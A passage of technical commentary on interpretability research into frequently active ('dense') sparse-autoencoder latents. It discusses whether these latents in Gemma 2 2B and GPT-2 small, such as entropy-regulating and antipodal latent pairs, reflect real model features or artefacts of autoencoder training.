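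Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the model's confidence. For each latent with a score above 0.3, they fixed the residual stream's component along its decoder vector at a constant value taken from the SAE's decoder bias. They measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed on 10,000 tokens of web text, and did the same for 50 randomly chosen latents.

Some of the nullspace-aligned latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, so the direction normally makes the model less confident. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the divisor of the final normalization frozen at its original value, the effect shrank substantially. Stolfo and colleagues had found the same pattern for entropy neurons in GPT-2. It suggests that much of the direction's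 influence on confidence comes through the rescaling of the residual stream. The rest presumably comes from ordinary changes to the logits, which is plausible because the direction need not lie entirely in the null space.

The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite partner, 13748, is also strongly correlated with the entropy of the prediction. Together with the ablation, this correlation indicates that the direction helps set the model's uncertainty as well as track it. The correlation alone could mean that the latents only track it.

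The random latents are a weak control. More than 99 per cent of latents in the layer are not dense, so nearly all of the 50 must have been sparse, and removing a sparse latent's direction usually takes little out of the stream. Removing a frequently used direction could change the stream's length, and therefore the entropy, just because more of that length lies along it. Comparing the nullspace-aligned latents with other dense latents, such as the one for R, would separate the effect of the null space from that of density.

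The ablation also applies to a whole direction at every position, including those where the latent is inactive. It therefore shows how the direction affects the model, but not how much of that effect occurs on tokens where the latent is active.

Other nullspace-aligned latents hardly changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track different signals, such as the one Cancedda linked to attention sinks in LLaMA2. That signal would be odd to find in layer 25, since no attention head comes after it and the last few layers of LLaMA2 remove the signal. It could be a remnant that the model doesn't completely erase because doing so wouldn't improve its predictions.

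Nobody has reported how often the entropy neurons in GPT-2 are active, but the results for Gemma give some indication. Latents that read from the same kind of directions are usually dense, and at least one pair of them regulates confidence. This makes sense because a model has some degree of confidence at every position, whatever the text is about. However, a latent is a different unit from a neuron, and a direction active most of the time could combine the output of many neurons that are each active less often.

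### Dense latents without a description

Next-letter and nullspace-aligned latents together make up at most 60 per cent of the dense latents in layer 25, and less if some latents belong to both classes. A latent can belong to both because the letter test uses only the ranking of the logit effects, which may all be very small. Some latents are also classified but still unexplained, such as the nullspace-aligned latents that have no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues say that they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents across all layers.

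Sun and colleagues found that one pair of dense latents per layer reconstructs most of the residual stream's first principal component, but the other dense latents do not lie mainly in the top five components. In layer 12, changing the SAE's size or sparsity neither removed the latents aligned with the first component nor added many more. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), a shorter workshop paper on the same question, reported more broadly that dense latents align with the stream's principal directions of variance.

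Individual counts may also depend on the particular SAE. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but represent it with different latents. Another SAE for layer 25 might therefore have 15 or 30 dense next-letter latents instead of 21. Sun and colleagues warn that latents that are active together most of the time may be mixtures of the model's dense features, because an SAE can reconstruct the residual stream equally well from such mixtures.

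Sun and colleagues identified the classes and their depths in one model, Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary size. They also examined GPT-2 small, but only for the geometry of its dense latents. It is unknown whether other models have more dense latents in their last layers than in their middle layers, and first letters might matter less in a model with a different vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary is five times as large as GPT-2's, so thousands of tokens start with each letter, and a single direction that shifts all their logits at once may be unusually useful.

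## Whether dense late latents come from the model or from the autoencoder

The roughly 105 dense latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B may reflect how researchers trained the SAE as well as how the model works. If a frequently active latent is an easy way to reduce reconstruction error, training may produce one whether or not the model uses the latent's direction as a feature.

### Recurring dense latents in GPT-2 small

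In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained many SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and examined the densest latents by hand. They repeatedly found the same four in SAEs of different sizes.

| Approximate density | Where the latent is most active |
|---|---|
| 40% | Late in the passage |
| 35% | Early in the passage, except at the first token |
| 30% | At the first token |
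| 20% | In repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess notation |

The density of the first-token latent is misleading. The passages were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6 per cent of positions are first tokens, and about 95 per cent of the latent's active positions must be elsewhere. Its activation is typically about 14.7 at the first token and much weaker at the other positions, where Gao and colleagues saw no pattern. They suspect the weak activations are interference.

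Gao and colleagues often found two latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors among the ten densest. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense latent of the pair always looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that this was an optimization failure, in which the opposite latent cancels the denser one's errors. For example, if the first-token latent has an activation of 2 when it should be off, its opposite can also activate at 2 to cancel it, whereas a better-trained SAE would leave both off.

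Still, the recurrence of the same latents suggests that something in the activations produces them. There is also separate evidence for the repetition latent. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that respond to a general signal that the text is repeating.

An SAE's settings can also make latents dense. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations at each position and set the rest to zero, so the densities of all latents sum to k. The average density is therefore 0.1 per cent with 32,768 latents and k = 32, but 25 per cent with 2,048 latents and k = 512, well above the usual cut-off for a dense latent. Gao and colleagues found that many latents became dense from about k = 256, and especially at 512, which is two thirds of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. They suggest that an SAE with so many active latents can do well by learning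 the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. These latents seemed noticeably less interpretable.

Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 partly because they wanted a layer that wasn't specialized for predicting the next token, and because their early SAEs for the last layer looked worse. Their conjecture therefore isn't directly about output-side latents.

### Training the dense latents away

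If dense latents are an artefact, it should be possible to train an SAE without them that performs almost as well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 with JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope. The standard training penalty for these SAEs is proportional to the sum of the latents' densities, so one latent active on 20 per cent of tokens adds as much to the penalty as ten latents each active on 2 per cent.

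They added a term that grows with the square of the density. Up to a constant, the penalty for a latent with density d becomes

d + d²/s

where s is the density at which the two terms are equal. If s = 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 for the single latent and 0.24 for the ten together, so density now costs more when a single latent accounts for it.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the density histogram almost unchanged. For the same number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

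Smith and colleagues measured interpretability much as Wang and colleagues did, by having a language model predict each latent's activations from a description. Their score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations. A plain average over latents barely reflects the dense ones because they are so few. If 990 latents have a density of 0.001 and a score of 0.8, and ten have a density of 0.3 and a score of 0.2, the plain average is 0.79. Weighting each latent by its density lowers the average to 0.35, which better reflects the latents a person would see active in a random text.

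The plain averages showed no clear pattern. On the weighted score, SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs did best when few latents were active. For most SAEs, the weighted score fell as more latents became active. With the new penalty, it eventually rose again, and the researchers could not explain why.

Part of the gain may come from splitting latents without making them more interpretable. The penalty is smaller for ten rarer latents than for one dense latent, so an SAE can lower it by splitting an uninterpretable latent into several equally uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, and say it is unclear whether anyone should remove dense latents at all. In the online discussion of the note, a reader objected that the dense latents might be basis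 directions of a subspace that the model uses densely. In that case, splitting them would improve the scores but make the SAE a worse account of the model. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausible and that they had offered the method as a proof of concept.

The score is also a poor guide to latents near the output because it is based on activating text. A latent that promotes R could score badly even though its effect is easy to describe. This probably matters less at layer 20 of 42. But applying the penalty to a final layer could break up next-letter latents, and the weighted score might count this as an improvement.

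The number of dense latents also depends on the type of SAE. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have more latents that are active on over a tenth of tokens than Gated SAEs do. One possible reason is that many older designs penalize the sum of the activations, as Bricken and colleagues' SAEs did. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that this older penalty would remove the high-frequency latents, but had not checked. They knew that it worsened the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

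### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues changed the activations the SAE is trained on, rather than how it is trained. They took a TopK SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and set that part of the activations to zero. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, training each SAE on a billion tokens of web text.

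With both dictionary sizes, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents than there were in the original SAE or in the comparison SAE. (The paper's introduction says that "virtually no" dense latents formed, while its results section says only that there were "much fewer".)

This is good evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. In a TopK SAE the densities have to add up to k, so when the dense latents disappeared, other latents must have become active more often. If training always produced a few very frequent latents, new ones could have formed in the remaining directions.

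The comparison probably removed more dimensions than the removal of the dense latents did, because a hundred dense latents that form opposite pairs span only about 50 dimensions, whereas a hundred unpaired latents span about 100. This makes it a stronger control than it looks, since the comparison SAE still had dense latents. But the control is also weak, because rarely active directions probably contain much less of the activations' variance. Removing random directions with the same total variance as the dense subspace would show whether that subspace matters for reasons other than its variance.

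Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps, which they take as further evidence against an artefact. This plateau shows that longer training would not remove the latents. But an optimization failure of the kind Gao and colleagues suspected could be just as stable, since training can settle early into a suboptimal solution.

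### Opposite latents as two halves of a line

A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite vectors to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as how far the model's confidence is above or below average. On this view, a pair of opposite latents is a normal way to represent a line in activation space.

Sun and colleagues measured how common such antipodal pairs are. They compared each latent i with every other latent j and took the highest value of

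cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

If the encoder vectors have a cosine of −0.95 and the decoder vectors a cosine of −0.97, the score is their product, 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but in practice the score came close to 1 only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B and in TopK SAEs for layer 25 of that model and the last layer of GPT-2 small.

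If the opposite latent in a pair cancels the denser latent's mistakes, it has to be active at the same positions, whereas if it represents the other side of a line, it has to be active at different ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most high-frequency latents have an opposite that is never active at the same time, which supports the idea that the pairs represent two sides of a line. Gao and colleagues' pairs in layer 8 of GPT-2 small could still be different, and checking when the latents in each pair are active would settle this.

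If a pair of latents represents one signed direction, counting latents gives the wrong number of dense directions. The direction is active whenever either latent is, and the two are never active together, so its density is the sum of theirs.

Suppose the position along a direction is normally distributed around zero, and each latent activates when the position is more than a certain number of standard deviations from zero on its side.

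| Threshold (standard deviations) | Density of each latent | Latents above 0.1 | Density of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |

The activations are the same in every row and only the SAE's threshold differs, yet the number of dense latents drops from two to zero. In the third row, the direction is dense although neither latent is.

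Counting directions instead of latents could therefore lower or raise the total in Gemma's layer 25. If all roughly 105 dense latents formed pairs with each other, they would cover only about 53 directions. But some pairs of latents just below the cut-off would add new dense directions.

Counting each pair of opposite latents as one direction could also change the comparison between layers. Sun and colleagues note that the antipodality scores of next-letter latents vary, so some of these latents may have no opposite. Suppose that a middle layer has 60 dense latents, all in pairs, and that 21 of the 105 in layer 25 are unpaired. The number of latents then rises 1.75-fold, from 60 to 105, while the number of directions rises 2.1-fold, from 30 to 63. If pairs are less common in the last layer, counting latents understates the late rise in directions.

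### Why a dense latent need not be a single feature

The retraining experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations. It can't show that the model uses that part, because it changes only the SAE's training data and doesn't test the model's predictions. If someone added strong random noise along one direction of the activations, an SAE would probably learn a pair of dense latents to reconstruct it. Retraining without that direction would remove the pair, even though the noise has no function in the model.

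A dense latent could also be the sum of many sparse features. Suppose that 30 features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently, and all point partly in the same direction. A latent that reads this direction is active whenever at least one of the features is, which happens on 26 per cent of tokens (1 − 0.99³⁰), often enough to make the latent dense. Removing the shared direction would eliminate the latent, as in the experiment, but leave the rest of each feature intact. Sun and colleagues expect that some of their dense latents are noisy sums of this kind and say that telling them apart from true dense features remains an open problem.

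Even when the model has several dense features, the SAE may not learn a separate latent for each. Suppose two signals vary along perpendicular directions. An SAE could represent them along those directions, or along two others, turned by 45 degrees, that each mix the two signals. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly. If each signal is present on only 1 per cent of tokens, the true directions need 0.02 active latents per token on average, while the turned ones need about 0.04, because each signal activates both latents. Training for sparsity therefore favours the true directions. But if both signals are always present, either version needs two active latents at every token, so training for sparsity favours neither.

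The latents that track position in Gemma may be an example. Sun and colleagues found that latents whose activity follows the distance from the last full stop also tend to follow the distance from the last line break. They suggest the SAE may have mixed two features, although the two distances are correlated in ordinary text. Mixing would also explain why the individual dense latents vary between random seeds.

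Some dense latents may partly reflect the way an SAE is built. Sun and colleagues found a group of frequently active latents, across all layers, whose decoder vectors line up with the decoder bias, the constant vector added to every reconstruction. This is possibly because the right amount of that vector varies between tokens, and the latents adjust it up or down. If so, the SAE would be splitting a quantity that varies in the model into a constant and a correction.

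Evidence that the model uses a dense direction has to come from interventions on the model itself. Such evidence exists for the direction of latents 14325 and 13748 in layer 25, because removing it made Gemma's predictions more confident. The evidence for next-letter latents is that they change a coherent set of logits, which the SAE was not trained to produce. A similar case is harder to make for the many dense latents that have no description yet.

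### Dense features in transcoders and in synthetic data

Researchers can't be certain what a model's true features are, but they can train SAEs on artificial data made from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only the most frequent features in such data, even though they explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered just 7 to 9 per cent of the features. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features behind them. The recovery of the most frequent features also suggests that high frequency alone is no reason to distrust a latent. This is only indirect evidence about dense latents, because the most frequent features in an artificial dataset need not be active on a tenth of tokens.

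Transcoders, which approximate feed-forward layers, provide a different check. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest of the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including features for content words, line breaks and commas, though they write that they had often assumed such features were noise.

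Chen and Batson were surprised that these features existed, since a dictionary of that size could have split them into many rarer ones. They suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. Their interpretations are informal, and they present the note as preliminary, but it shows that dense features also occur outside SAEs.

They found no antipodal pairs. Of the two features closest to opposite in meaning, one is active where a sentence is unlikely to end and the other where a sentence or clause could end, but their decoder vectors have a cosine of only −0.14. The features for content words, line breaks and commas have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, so their outputs partly overlap.

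As Chen and Batson point out, this difference makes sense because an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. A transcoder feature represents a step in the computation that writes a certain vector under certain conditions, and there is no general reason to expect the model to write the opposite vector when those conditions are reversed. The dense pairs in SAEs may therefore represent real signals, while their number and arrangement depend on the method.

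The ten features in Chen and Batson's note are too few to show whether dense features become more common near the output. The three that they place by depth are all in early layers, and respond to content words, line breaks and commas. The two about sentence endings may be closer to output-side features, since whether a sentence can end affects whether a full stop comes next.
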